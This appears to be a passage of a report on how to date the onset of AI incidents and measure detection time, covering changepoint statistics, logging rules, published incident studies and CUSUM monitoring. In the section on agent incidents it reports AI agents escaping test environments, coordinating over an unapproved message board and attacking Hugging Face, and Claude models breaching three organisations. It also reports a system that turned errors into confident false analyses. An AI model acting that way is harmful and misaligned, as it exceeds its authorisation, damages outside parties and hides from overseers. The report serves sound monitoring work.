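*Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) analyses a complete record after the fact to locate when the data changed. The method needs no description of the data before or after the change, but it assumes that the order of the observations within each period carries no information. Hospital data would need some adjustment first, because patients on a Saturday night differ from those on a Monday morning.

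The set is narrow when the change is large and the data are plentiful. By a standard approximation for a sudden change in a percentage, a 95 per cent interval extends on each side of the best estimate by about

11 × p(1 − p) ÷ (change in p)² patients

where p is the average of the old and new shares. If the triage fault cut the share of urgent scores from 20 to 10 per cent, this is about 140 patients, or one day's arrivals. For the interpreter problem, with a fall from 20 to 15 per cent, it is about 635 patients. At 12 a day, that is 53 days, so a best estimate of 15 April means a start anywhere between late February and early June.

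*Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) argues that such an interval matters for public safety and accountability because it defines the window for public warnings and regulatory enforcement. The hospital could use the early end of the interval to decide which patients to contact, since using a single best date could leave out seven weeks of patients.

These methods assume one abrupt change, so they suit drift poorly. A method that looks for one step, given only the 44 weeks in which accuracy slid from 94 to 89.6 per cent, would place the change near week 22, even though nothing distinct happened then.

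A change in the data can also have an innocent cause. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses clinical AI systems whose outputs another AI system judges. If clinicians start to disagree with the judge more often, the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases may have changed. The paper proposes monitoring that disagreement with statistical tests that researchers have applied retrospectively to death records from the Bristol heart surgery scandal and the murders by the British doctor Harold Shipman. Hospital investigators would likewise have to check whether patients who speak through an interpreter were less ill that spring.

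### Missing logs

With only the six months of logs that the AI Act requires, auditors on 10 September could trace the interpreter problem back no further than 10 March, which is already after the start of the interval. By 10 December the logs would begin on 10 June, after the whole interval, and every remaining score would come from the faulty period. Investigators could still see that the scores were unfair by comparing patients, but no method could find when the scores changed without records from before the change.

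Privacy rules can have a similar effect. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They want logs detailed enough to trace an incident, but also advise organisations to collect as little personal data as possible and to avoid health data unless it is essential. A hospital could delete individual records and keep daily counts, such as how many patients used an interpreter and how many of those the model rated urgent. Investigators could use the counts to estimate when the scores changed, but they could not run the deleted records through the model again.

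When the evidence of when an incident began is gone, a rule has to set the start date. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which covers computer incidents at financial firms and is not specific to AI, requires firms to measure an incident's duration from when it occurred. A firm that cannot determine that moment measures from detection. If it learns that the incident began earlier, it measures from the first trace in its logs or other data, and if it cannot verify those records, it makes an estimate.

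Starting the clock at detection works tolerably for measuring duration but badly for time to detect, which becomes zero. A hospital that copied the rule could delete its logs and appear to find every such fault immediately. Recording the start as unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues' template allows, is safer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models takes a middle course. According to act legal, providers must give start and end dates, or their best approximations if the precise dates are unclear.

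### When a recurring failure is one incident

The financial regulation also counts repeated minor incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such clusters every month, although the smallest are exempt. Two crashes of the hospital's scan queue in March and May, both caused by the same memory fault, could qualify under a similar rule.

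That rule determines what a firm must report, but using it to measure detection times would distort them. If staff noticed each crash within an hour, measuring from the first crash to the discovery of the second would give a single detection time of two months. A better test is whether the system worked properly between the crashes. If it did, each failure has its own onset, and the hospital can link the two records by cause. If the repair in March never worked, the same incident continued, and the hospital had already detected it in March.

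Anthropic's three bugs overlapped but had different causes, which is a reason to count them separately. Using the latest possible detection dates, detection took 30 days for the routing error, eight for the corrupted output and nine for the word-choice bug (counted from 26 August), an average of about 16 days. If the bugs are instead treated as a single incident that began on 5 August and that Anthropic had recognised by its first listed rollback on 2 September, detection took 28 days.

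Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a failure that spreads across many deployments of one model. If the triage supplier installs the broken release at 20 hospitals over a month, each hospital needs its own onset date to measure how quickly its monitoring detects the failure. The supplier needs the date of the first installation, because detecting the failure there could have allowed it to warn the other 19 hospitals.

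### Reporting a range

Organizations can handle these disagreements by reporting a range and stating the rule behind each end. The hospital would write that it detected the triage fault 14 days after the release and seven days after the first alert. Readers could then see how much the result depends on the chosen start, and the hospital could not report only the shorter time.

A range is hard to compare with a target that falls inside it. The hospital's MTTD for March is 114 hours if the triage fault began with the release but 58 hours if it began with the first alert. A three-day target (72 hours) lies between the two, so a regulator still has to decide which figure counts before judging whether the hospital met it.

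A range can also mix up two kinds of uncertainty. In the drift case, "4 to 44 weeks" reflects two known start weeks, and the hospital has to decide which one to use. In the interpreter case, the hospital may have decided that the incident began with the first unfair score but still not know whether that score came in February or June. More data would help only in the interpreter case.

A target therefore needs one onset rule for each pattern of failure, fixed before anything goes wrong. For a bad release, onset could be the first output that a working version would have got right, or the installation date if nobody can replay the logs. For drift, it could be the breach of a published tolerance, with the estimated start of the decline reported beside it. Reporting the range across onset rules next to the headline figure is still useful because it shows how much of a good result comes from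 the choice of rule. If the start can't be dated at all, the hospital can report only how far back its evidence goes, such as "at least six months" for an audit in December.

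## How long recorded AI incidents went unnoticed

Once an organisation has settled when an incident began, it will want to know whether it detected the incident quickly. A bank can compare its detection time for a network break-in with the figures that Mandiant and IBM publish every year, but a hospital with a faulty triage model has much less data for comparison. Most records of AI incidents show who noticed a failure or when the public heard about it. The few that give the time from start to detection cover a small number of incidents or depend on one person's judgement.

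### When people notice before the monitors do

The largest record comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and compares them with the same number of incidents from its other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite the study's figure of 38.3 per cent as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring.

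| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in arbitrary units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The 38.3 per cent of incidents that people found first includes those found by engineers as well as customers, so the customers' share is smaller. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the reports from monitors and 6.6 per cent of those from people. Excluding them raises people's share to about 39 per cent.

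Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the services: 45.9 per cent of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Each monitor in the AI services accounted for about four reported incidents, against 1.3 elsewhere. The AI monitors may have covered fewer kinds of failure, but a single fault that repeatedly set off the same monitor would also raise the figure.

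Wrong answers are part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported them, and a fault like the one in the triage model would count as a wrong answer. But of the high-severity incidents they examined in depth, only 14.5 per cent involved invalid output, meaning poor answers or malfunctioning content filters. The others were failed deployments (35.7 per cent) and degraded performance (49.8 per cent). If the mix was similar across all the incidents, people must also have been the first to report many slow or broken services, which monitors are supposed to detect well.

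Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor reported them, partly because the monitor's ticket often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Monitors may also tend to catch familiar failures, which are easier to fix.

The study gives no detection times, and it reports time to mitigate without a unit because Microsoft's policy didn't allow absolute numbers. The share of incidents that people report doesn't show how long detection took either. People found all three of the hospital's failures in March, after one hour, five hours and 14 days.

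In the later Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues, automated checks were the first to detect about 74 per cent of incidents, and the other 26 per cent were first detected in other ways. The drop from 38 per cent in the earlier study may reflect better monitoring, but the studies cover different kinds of incidents. The later one includes only serious incidents on a single platform, all of which produced an error code, while the earlier one includes incidents of every severity and many unfinished products.

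### Silent failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives durations, but for a much smaller system, a personal assistant that Wu runs on a single Mac. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs with the help of language models, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed no problem. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks at the time.

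Wu reports that the silence lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. These are some of the failures:

| Failure | Time unnoticed, according to Wu | What hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply to the user arrived blank | 13 hours | Each component was working as designed |
| A component switched to a mode without filtering | 5 days | Nobody read the log line that announced the switch |
| A monitoring script stopped working | 7 days | Nothing monitored the monitor |
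| A weekly review presented leftover headings as findings | Weeks | The text looked plausible, and a status file recorded success |
| Backups to an external disk failed | 60 days | The operating system blocked the diagnostic tools, which then returned empty results |

For several weeks of the 60 days, Wu was testing and rejecting six explanations for the failed backups, so somebody already knew there was a problem. Wu also calls the episode a "60-day investigation". The time to detect must have been shorter than 60 days, but Wu does not give the date when anyone first noticed. The weeks spent on diagnosis also weaken Wu's claim that silent failures take ten to 100 times as long to detect as to repair.

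A test or the next run quickly exposed ordinary coding mistakes. The failures that lasted longest were in places where no test ran, such as a forgotten manual installation step, the operating system's permissions, and the monitors themselves. Wu concludes that detection time depends on how far a failure is from anything that observes it, not on how complicated the code is.

#### Who found them

People who read the system's output found about 70 per cent of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu labels this share as qualitative, so it is an estimate. The software tests found almost none, but this is because Wu selected silent failures, and a failure caught by a test doesn't count as silent.

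Wu now sets aside half an hour a week, or about 26 hours a year, for reading the output, and nobody may write code during that time. If this were the only check and it caught everything, a failure would go unnoticed for three and a half days on average, compared with 15 days under the hospital's monthly check.

Reading was so useful partly because some failures produced fluent text. In four of the 22 incidents, the system turned an error or unlabelled information into a confident false statement. In one, error messages got into the material for a daily report, and the language model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at a well-known AI company. A monitor that checks only whether the report arrives on time and has the right format would have found nothing wrong.

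Wu has tried to automate some of the reading with a language model that criticises the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it also wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off, so its findings need checking too.

#### Checks for failures that had already happened

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's governance checks could have caught them. The checks would not have fully caught any of the 15, but would have given a partial warning for two. In 12 cases, the cause was a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

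This is one reason an organisation's past detection times are a limited guide to its future ones. After March, the hospital can add a check for missing blood results and catch the same fault within minutes. The check won't detect the interpreter problem, which has a different cause, so the hospital's next detection time could still be several months.

Sixty-seven of Wu's checks had never worked. For months they ran an empty instruction, reported success and counted towards the system's apparent coverage. Wu discovered this only after breaking a rule to test a new check, which failed to respond.

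#### How far the results apply elsewhere

Wu acknowledges the study's limits. It covers one system over eight weeks, and Wu thinks the operator may be unusually attentive. Wu wrote up the incidents with the AI model Claude, which also drafted the paper, and nobody independent checked how they classified the failures. The study also leaves out failures that were still undetected in June.

Wu also says other people might classify two or three of the incidents differently. For instance, the evening digest failed two days in a row and did send an alert, though without a useful cause. Somebody who reads such an alert has detected the failure, even if they can't yet explain it.

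The 70 per cent figure probably depends a good deal on who reads the output. Wu knows the system well and sees most of what it produces. An emergency doctor sees only a few patients at a time, and a score that is too low looks like an ordinary mistake. The hospital might need somebody to read many scores together to get the same benefit.

### Public incidents that no monitor flagged

Bajaj looked at a wider range of systems, coding 36 publicly documented incidents from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In another, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger about a refund rule that did not exist. Both false answers looked like normal ones.

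Bajaj labels 19 of the 36 incidents, or 53 per cent, as silent. The study also gives a median time to detect for each kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Integration between the model and other software | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Evaluation, where the measurement itself is faulty | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
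| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| All | 36 | 19 | 72 hours |

The order is believable because ordinary monitoring can detect the errors that infrastructure failures cause, while a faulty evaluation hides other problems as well as itself. The median for evaluation failures is 360 times the median for infrastructure failures, far less than the six orders of magnitude, or millionfold difference, that Bajaj describes.

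The figure of 53 per cent partly reflects Bajaj's definition, which counts every evaluation failure as silent. Without the five evaluation failures, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45 per cent.

The labels also conflict with the reported detection times. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one discovered weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Eight of the 13 safety incidents are labelled silent, so the median for all 13 should be at least a week, but the study reports 72 hours. The median for all 36 incidents has the same problem. Perhaps Bajaj labelled failures by how people found them, regardless of the delay, or had times for only some of the incidents.

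Most of the medians are also whole numbers of days, which suggests that they come from estimates rather than logs. In one of Bajaj's examples, developers complained in March 2023 that GPT-4 was behaving differently, although nobody had announced an update. Bajaj puts detection at about 168 hours after the change began, but without an announcement or the provider's records, anyone outside the company would probably have had to estimate when that was.

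#### How Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents

Bajaj chose the incidents by hand, and cases that reach courts and regulators tend to be serious. Bajaj rated 81 per cent of the 36 as high or critical severity. Outages seldom end in court, which may be why only four of the incidents are infrastructure failures. In Microsoft's sample of serious incidents, half involved degraded performance. The share of silent incidents would be lower if the collection had more outages, and higher if it could include failures nobody has found. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 68 per cent.

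The collection also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which is not AI. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post office branches. The case is a grave example of an organisation trusting a computer's output, but it provides little evidence about how fast people detect AI failures. Removing it would hardly change the result. If Bajaj labelled Horizon as silent, 18 of the remaining 35 incidents, or 51 per cent, would still be silent.

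The study's abstract refers to 50 "real-world" incidents, but 14 are composites that Bajaj put together from anonymised patterns of failure at companies. Bajaj leaves them out of the 53 per cent figure and points out that including them gives 52 per cent. The similarity is weak evidence that the figure is right, because Bajaj both wrote the composites and labelled the real cases.

A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents without seeing Bajaj's answers and agreed on all 20. However, Bajaj gave the engineer only definitions of the kinds of failure, such as drift or infrastructure, so their agreement doesn't show that another person would have called the same incidents silent.

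For these reasons, the 72-hour median is a poor benchmark for a hospital or a regulator. The study better supports the more modest claim that many AI failures serious enough to become public did so without any monitor raising an alert.

### From an agent's first action to public disclosure

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contains 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. They range from agents that escaped a test environment to compromises of software that other companies depend on. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure by the company involved was 70 days.

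Disclosure time, like the hospital's 49 days from release to public statement, covers much more than detection. An incident with a 70-day disclosure time could have gone unnoticed for 69 days, or the operator could have noticed it on the first day and spent the rest of the time investigating, repairing the weakness and deciding what to publish.

The figure does limit how long detection could have taken in some cases. A company can't disclose an incident before it knows about it, so any operator that disclosed its own incident within 70 days also detected it within 70 days. For the half of the incidents that took longer to disclose, the limit is higher. The ledger also leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

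Long disclosure times may sometimes be justified. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but said the right time depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the weakness. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, said operators may need to contact users before telling the public. Affected people may therefore learn of an incident well before it is publicly disclosed.

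The disclosures rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. Fewer than a quarter of the 59 incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only about seven (12 per cent) came with the exact model and version. If operators reported the onset and detection dates separately, on a form like the one Sidhu and colleagues propose, Manifold could calculate time to detect directly.

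### Detection by the victim and by the operator

An AI agent can harm an organisation that has no connection with the company running the agent. The victim may notice the damage days before the operator does, or the operator may find it in its own logs before the victim suspects anything. The time to detect the same incident therefore differs between the two organisations.

If nobody on the ward had answered the patient's call about the hospital's dosing error until 9 a.m. the next day, the patient would have detected the error after five hours and the hospital after 23. Meanwhile, other patients would have continued to receive the wrong dose.

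Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how this works with agents:

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 11 July | As early as April |
| Detection by the victim | By 16 July | Unknown |
| Detection by the operator | 20 July | By 30 July, exact date unknown |
| Disclosure by the victim | 16 July | Unknown |
| Disclosure by the operator | Between 20 and 31 July | 30 July |

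#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports that OpenAI revealed this before the end of the month.

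Counting from 11 July, Hugging Face took at most five days to detect the attack and OpenAI took nine. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack four days after the attack became public. OpenAI's MTTD should count this incident as nine days. A database that recorded only the earliest detection would show five days or less, which would credit OpenAI for Hugging Face's monitoring.

Plenty of evidence was available to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, so even one message between them was a sign that something had gone wrong. Anyone who had read the board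 during the attack could have recognised the problem a week earlier.

#### Anthropic's three breaches

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. If the earliest breach happened in April, Anthropic disclosed it 91 to 120 days later, which is longer than the median in Manifold's ledger. Anthropic's time to detect that breach could be anything up to 120 days.

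The single disclosure date also hides differences between the breaches. If one organisation was breached in April and another in July, each would have its own time to detect.

These incidents all happened during tests, when one might expect the operator to watch its models closely. The two cases show that the operator may not be the first to notice an incident even when a test is supervised, but they are too few to show that operators are generally slow.

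#### What each date is useful for

A target for the operator should use the operator's detection date, because usually only the operator can stop the agent. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not switch off agents running on someone else's. The victim's detection date is more useful for judging how long the victim was exposed before it could start to protect itself.

A victim may also detect a break-in without knowing that an AI agent was behind it. The victim then records it as an ordinary break-in, and nobody counts it as an AI incident until the operator comes forward or an investigator traces it. Until then, the victim's detection time is missing from any collection of AI incidents, even though it is good evidence.

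When an operator learns of an incident often depends on the victim. If the affected organisation knows whom to contact and the operator answers, the operator may find out only a few hours after the victim does. If the victim can't identify the source, the operator has to find the incident on its own. An operator could therefore shorten its time to detect by giving outsiders an easy way to report problems, without improving its monitoring.

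Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to see harms with diffuse effects, and that finding them then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, such as bug reports, complaints to the police or news stories. But the people affected may not notice the harm either. A patient who speaks through an interpreter has no way of knowing that they waited 20 minutes longer than other people, so neither the hospital nor its patients would have noticed the interpreter problem without the audit.

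Wu recommends that every report on an agent incident record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Readers can then tell whether a short time to detect came from the operator's own monitoring or from an alert victim.

### Measured times and survey answers

Break-ins by human attackers also went unnoticed for longer when an outsider reported them. Mandiant's overall median was 14 days. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), companies that found the intruder themselves did so after about nine days, while those that heard from an outsider had a median of 25 days, up from 11 days a year earlier.

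Outsiders can report only the intruders that a company's own monitoring hasn't already caught. If the company finds an intruder on day nine, no outsider can report that intruder on day 25. The cases left for outsiders probably involve more careful attackers, so the 16-day difference doesn't measure how much longer an outsider's warning takes to arrive. A similar selection would affect a comparison between AI incidents that operators found and those that victims found.

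The software company ServiceNow polled cybersecurity leaders about incidents involving AI agents, whereas Mandiant's figures come from investigations. ITPro reports that 88 per cent of the British firms in the poll had experienced such an incident in the past year, and that 36 per cent of respondents said they could contain one in under 24 hours.

ITPro's account does not say when the 24 hours begin. If they begin with the agent's first action, more than a third of the respondents can both detect and contain an incident within a day. Companies in Mandiant's investigations took about nine days just to detect an intruder, even when they found it themselves. Agents may be easier to notice than human attackers because they don't usually try to hide for months. But respondents may also have counted from the first alert, or described what they think their team could do instead of what it has done.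 ServiceNow, which used the results to warn that many firms are unprepared, has a commercial interest in companies buying better tools.

The respondents could answer only for the incidents and agents they knew about. Of the security teams, 53 per cent had a full and accurate record of every agent in use, and 24 per cent had discovered unregistered agents. Only 31 per cent could monitor in real time what their agents had access to. A security chief who doesn't know about an agent will not know how long its failures have lasted, but can still truthfully report that the team contains every incident it finds within a day.

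## How false alarms and late outcomes slow detection

Even a working monitor on the right system can take days to report a fault, because it has to distinguish the fault from ordinary variation. Suppose a hospital network uses one AI model to read chest X-rays. The model gets 5 per cent of readings wrong until a software update raises its error rate to 8 per cent. Radiologists check 100 randomly chosen readings a day, so after the update they find an average of eight errors a day instead of five. But even before the update, they found eight or more errors on about one day in eight. If the network raised an alarm on every such day, it would have about 47 false alarms a year.

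With a limit of 12 errors a day, the network would have a false alarm only about every eight months, but detecting the fault would take about ten days on average. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes this trade-off. A "trigger-happy" monitor raises alarms before anything has changed, while one set too strictly against false alarms is slow to report a real change. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a guide to monitoring AI in hospitals, recommends capping the rate of false alarms and then minimizing the delay within that cap.

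### Page's running total

A daily limit wastes information, because it ignores what happened the day before. Three days with ten errors each would be strong evidence of a fault, but none of them would reach the limit of 12. In 1954 the statistician Page proposed a method that carries evidence forward, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. For the X-ray model, it works like this:

1. Score each checked reading by how much better it fits the degraded model than the normal one. An error is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as likely from the degraded model, so it scores ln 1.6 = +0.47. A correct reading is slightly less likely from the degraded model, so it scores ln(92 ÷ 95) = −0.03.
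2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

| Reading | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.03 | 0 (after reset) |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.47 | 0.88 |

Each error raises the running total by about as much as 15 correct readings lower it. The normal model makes one error for every 19 correct readings, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The degraded model makes one for every 11 or 12, so the total climbs.

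The reset keeps past good performance from delaying detection of a later decline. Without it, the total would be about −255 after a normal year, and the degraded model would take more than ten months just to bring it back to zero.

### The shortest possible delay

The threshold determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Statisticians measure this with the average run length to false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm if nothing changes. For the network, one false alarm a year means an average run length of 365 × 100 = 36,500 readings.

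Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how fast a monitor can be with a given run length. He measured the average delay in the worst case, when the fault begins at the least favourable moment. For a CUSUM, this is when the running total is at zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give his result for the smallest achievable delay:

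delay in readings ≈ ln(average run length) ÷ Kullback–Leibler divergence

The numerator is the amount of evidence the monitor needs before it raises an alarm. A running total of ln 36,500, or about 10.5, means the readings since the last reset are 36,500 times as likely if the model has degraded as if it is working normally.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the degraded state from the normal one is the amount of evidence that each reading adds, on average, once the fault has begun. It equals the average score of a reading from the degraded model:

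0.08 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05) + 0.92 × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.95) = 0.0081

The delay is therefore 10.5 ÷ 0.0081, or about 1,300 readings, which takes 13 days at 100 readings a day. At 1,000 readings a day, one false alarm a year means a run length of 365,000 readings. The delay is then about 1,590 readings, or 1.6 days.

These figures are too high for such a small change, because Lorden's formula is accurate only when the run length is extremely long. A CUSUM with a threshold of 10.5 will average no more than one false alarm a year, but here it would average less than one a century. The network could roughly halve the threshold and still have only one false alarm a year. An approximation by the statistician Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity, estimates the run length for any given threshold and so gives shorter delays:

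| | Lorden's formula | Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay with 100 checked readings a day | 13 days | 6 days |
| Delay with 1,000 a day | 1.6 days | 0.85 days |
| Readings needed for an average delay of 48 hours | About 780 a day | About 360 a day |

At 100 readings a day, the CUSUM has a shorter detection delay and fewer false alarms than the limit of 12 errors. But radiologists would have to check several times as many readings a day to bring the average delay down to 48 hours.

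Moustakides proved in 1986 that no method with the same run length as the CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky. The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the network knows both error rates. A supplier that promises faster detection from the same 100 readings must therefore expect a bigger fault or accept more false alarms.

In practice, the network may not know either rate exactly. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) presents a monitor for this situation. After every new outcome, it splits the record at each possible date of change and tests whether errors are more common after the split. In simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given both rates. It also raised false alarms slightly less often than intended. With a target of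 one false alarm per 500 outcomes and a true error rate of 5 per cent, it averaged one per about 630 outcomes.

The size of the fault affects detection time more than the choice of method does. If the update had raised the error rate to 20 per cent, 100 readings a day would be enough to detect it in less than a day by either estimate. At 6.5 per cent, each reading would add only about a quarter as much evidence as at 8 per cent.

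### A fault in one small group

Suppose the update affects only X-rays from portable machines, which make up 5 per cent of the total. The error rate for these rises from 5 to 8 per cent, but the overall rate rises only to 5.15 per cent. Even a CUSUM tuned for such a small rise would take about six months on average to raise an alarm, by Siegmund's approximation. Since it would also raise a false alarm about once a year, staff would have little reason to trust its alarms.

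If the network monitored portable X-rays separately, only five of the 100 daily checks would apply, and with one false alarm a year, detection would take about 186 days by Lorden's formula or 46 by Siegmund's approximation. Radiologists could shorten this by checking more portable X-rays, if they knew that portable machines were the problem.

If they did not know, they might monitor 20 groups of equal size. To keep the total to one false alarm a year, they could allow each group's monitor only one every 20 years. The average delay in detecting a fault in one group would then be nearly four months, even by Siegmund's approximation. Monitoring more groups makes a fault less likely to stay hidden in the overall average, but slows detection within each group.

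### Outcomes that arrive late

These calculations assume that radiologists know immediately whether a reading was right. For some findings, they have to wait for a biopsy or a second scan. If every result arrives 30 days late, the detection delay at 100 readings a day rises from 13 days to 43 by Lorden's formula, or from 6 to 36 by Siegmund's approximation.

Checking more readings can shorten the six or 13 days but not the 30-day wait for outcomes. Even a network that checked every X-ray would have no outcomes for X-rays read after the update until 30 days had passed, so it could not meet a 48-hour target by monitoring outcomes. If the model reads 1,000 X-rays a day, it would make about 900 extra errors in those 30 days.

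Late outcomes are common. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank can confirm only once a dispute is over, and loan defaults, which happen months after the decision to lend. If the delay doesn't depend on the model's decision or the right answer, the measured error rate is only out of date, but otherwise it can be wrong. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so it can't count the applicants it was wrong to reject, however long it waits.

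The X-ray network could have a similar problem. A patient whose X-ray the model flags may have a biopsy within weeks, while a patient whose tumour it misses may not learn of it until a year later. If the update makes the model miss more tumours, the first outcomes to arrive will come mostly from patients it flagged, and those outcomes could look as good as before.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how late outcomes delay an alarm, using a simulated classifier that handles 300 cases a day and slowly gets worse. The monitor tracks precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and raises an alarm when precision falls more than 5 per cent below its starting level. With immediate outcomes, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With outcomes a week late, it came several steps later (each step was about 1.7 days). With delays of months to years, described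 in the paper as realistic in mental health, there was no alarm during the simulated period.

### Substitutes for late outcomes

An organisation that can't wait for outcomes can monitor something that changes sooner. Each common substitute can miss a harmful change or react to a harmless one:

| Signal | What it measures | Misses a harmful change when | Flags a harmless change when |
|---|---|---|---|
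| Input drift | Whether new cases look different from old ones | Similar cases now need different answers | The mix of cases changes but the model handles it well |
| Model confidence | How sure the model is of its answers | The model is confidently wrong | Cases get harder but the model still gets them right |
| Automated graders | Whether another AI model approves of the output | The grader makes the same mistake | The style of the output changes, or someone updates the grader |
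| Human overrides | How often staff reject the output | Staff trust the model or can't see the error | New staff or a new policy lead to more overrides |

#### Input drift

Monitoring input drift would have worked well for the triage fault in March, because every patient suddenly had normal blood results. A common measure of drift is the population stability index. For each category of case, the analyst multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift.

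Suppose a retirement village opens near the hospital, and the share of patients over 65 rises from 30 to 55 per cent. The index is

0.25 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.30) − 0.25 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.70) = 0.26

An index that measures changes in a model's input data can trigger an alarm when the patient population gets older, even if the model scores older patients just as well as younger ones. But if a new strain of flu makes the same symptoms more dangerous, the index may stay near zero while the model underestimates the risk for many patients.

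Statistical tests of input drift can also detect differences too small to matter when they are run on large amounts of data. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues. Every test found a highly significant shift, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

Input drift can still be quick to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates a clinic that collects 100 CT images a day. In the first month, up to 1 per cent of each day's images were unlike those the model was built for, and in the second month 3 to 5 per cent were. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart raised an alarm two days after the change, while a chart with fixed daily limits did so on day 34, a few days into the second month. These times measure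 how long it took to notice unsuitable images, which the model may or may not have misread.

#### Confidence and outputs

A model's confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy without any outcomes. If the model gives each of 100 answers a confidence of 90 per cent, and its confidence has been reliable, about 90 of them should be right. A widely used open-source method from the company NannyML works this way. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that the estimate typically becomes too optimistic when the relationship between the cases and the right answers changes. The model's confidence does not adjust to this change.

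Another option is to track how often a model reports each finding. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, applied a CUSUM to the outputs of commercial AI tools for chest X-rays to detect when a tool began to report a finding too often or too rarely. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but acknowledge that this may not account for every change in the mix of cases. A winter outbreak of pneumonia, for example, could make a tool appear to over-report pneumonia.

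#### Graders and overrides

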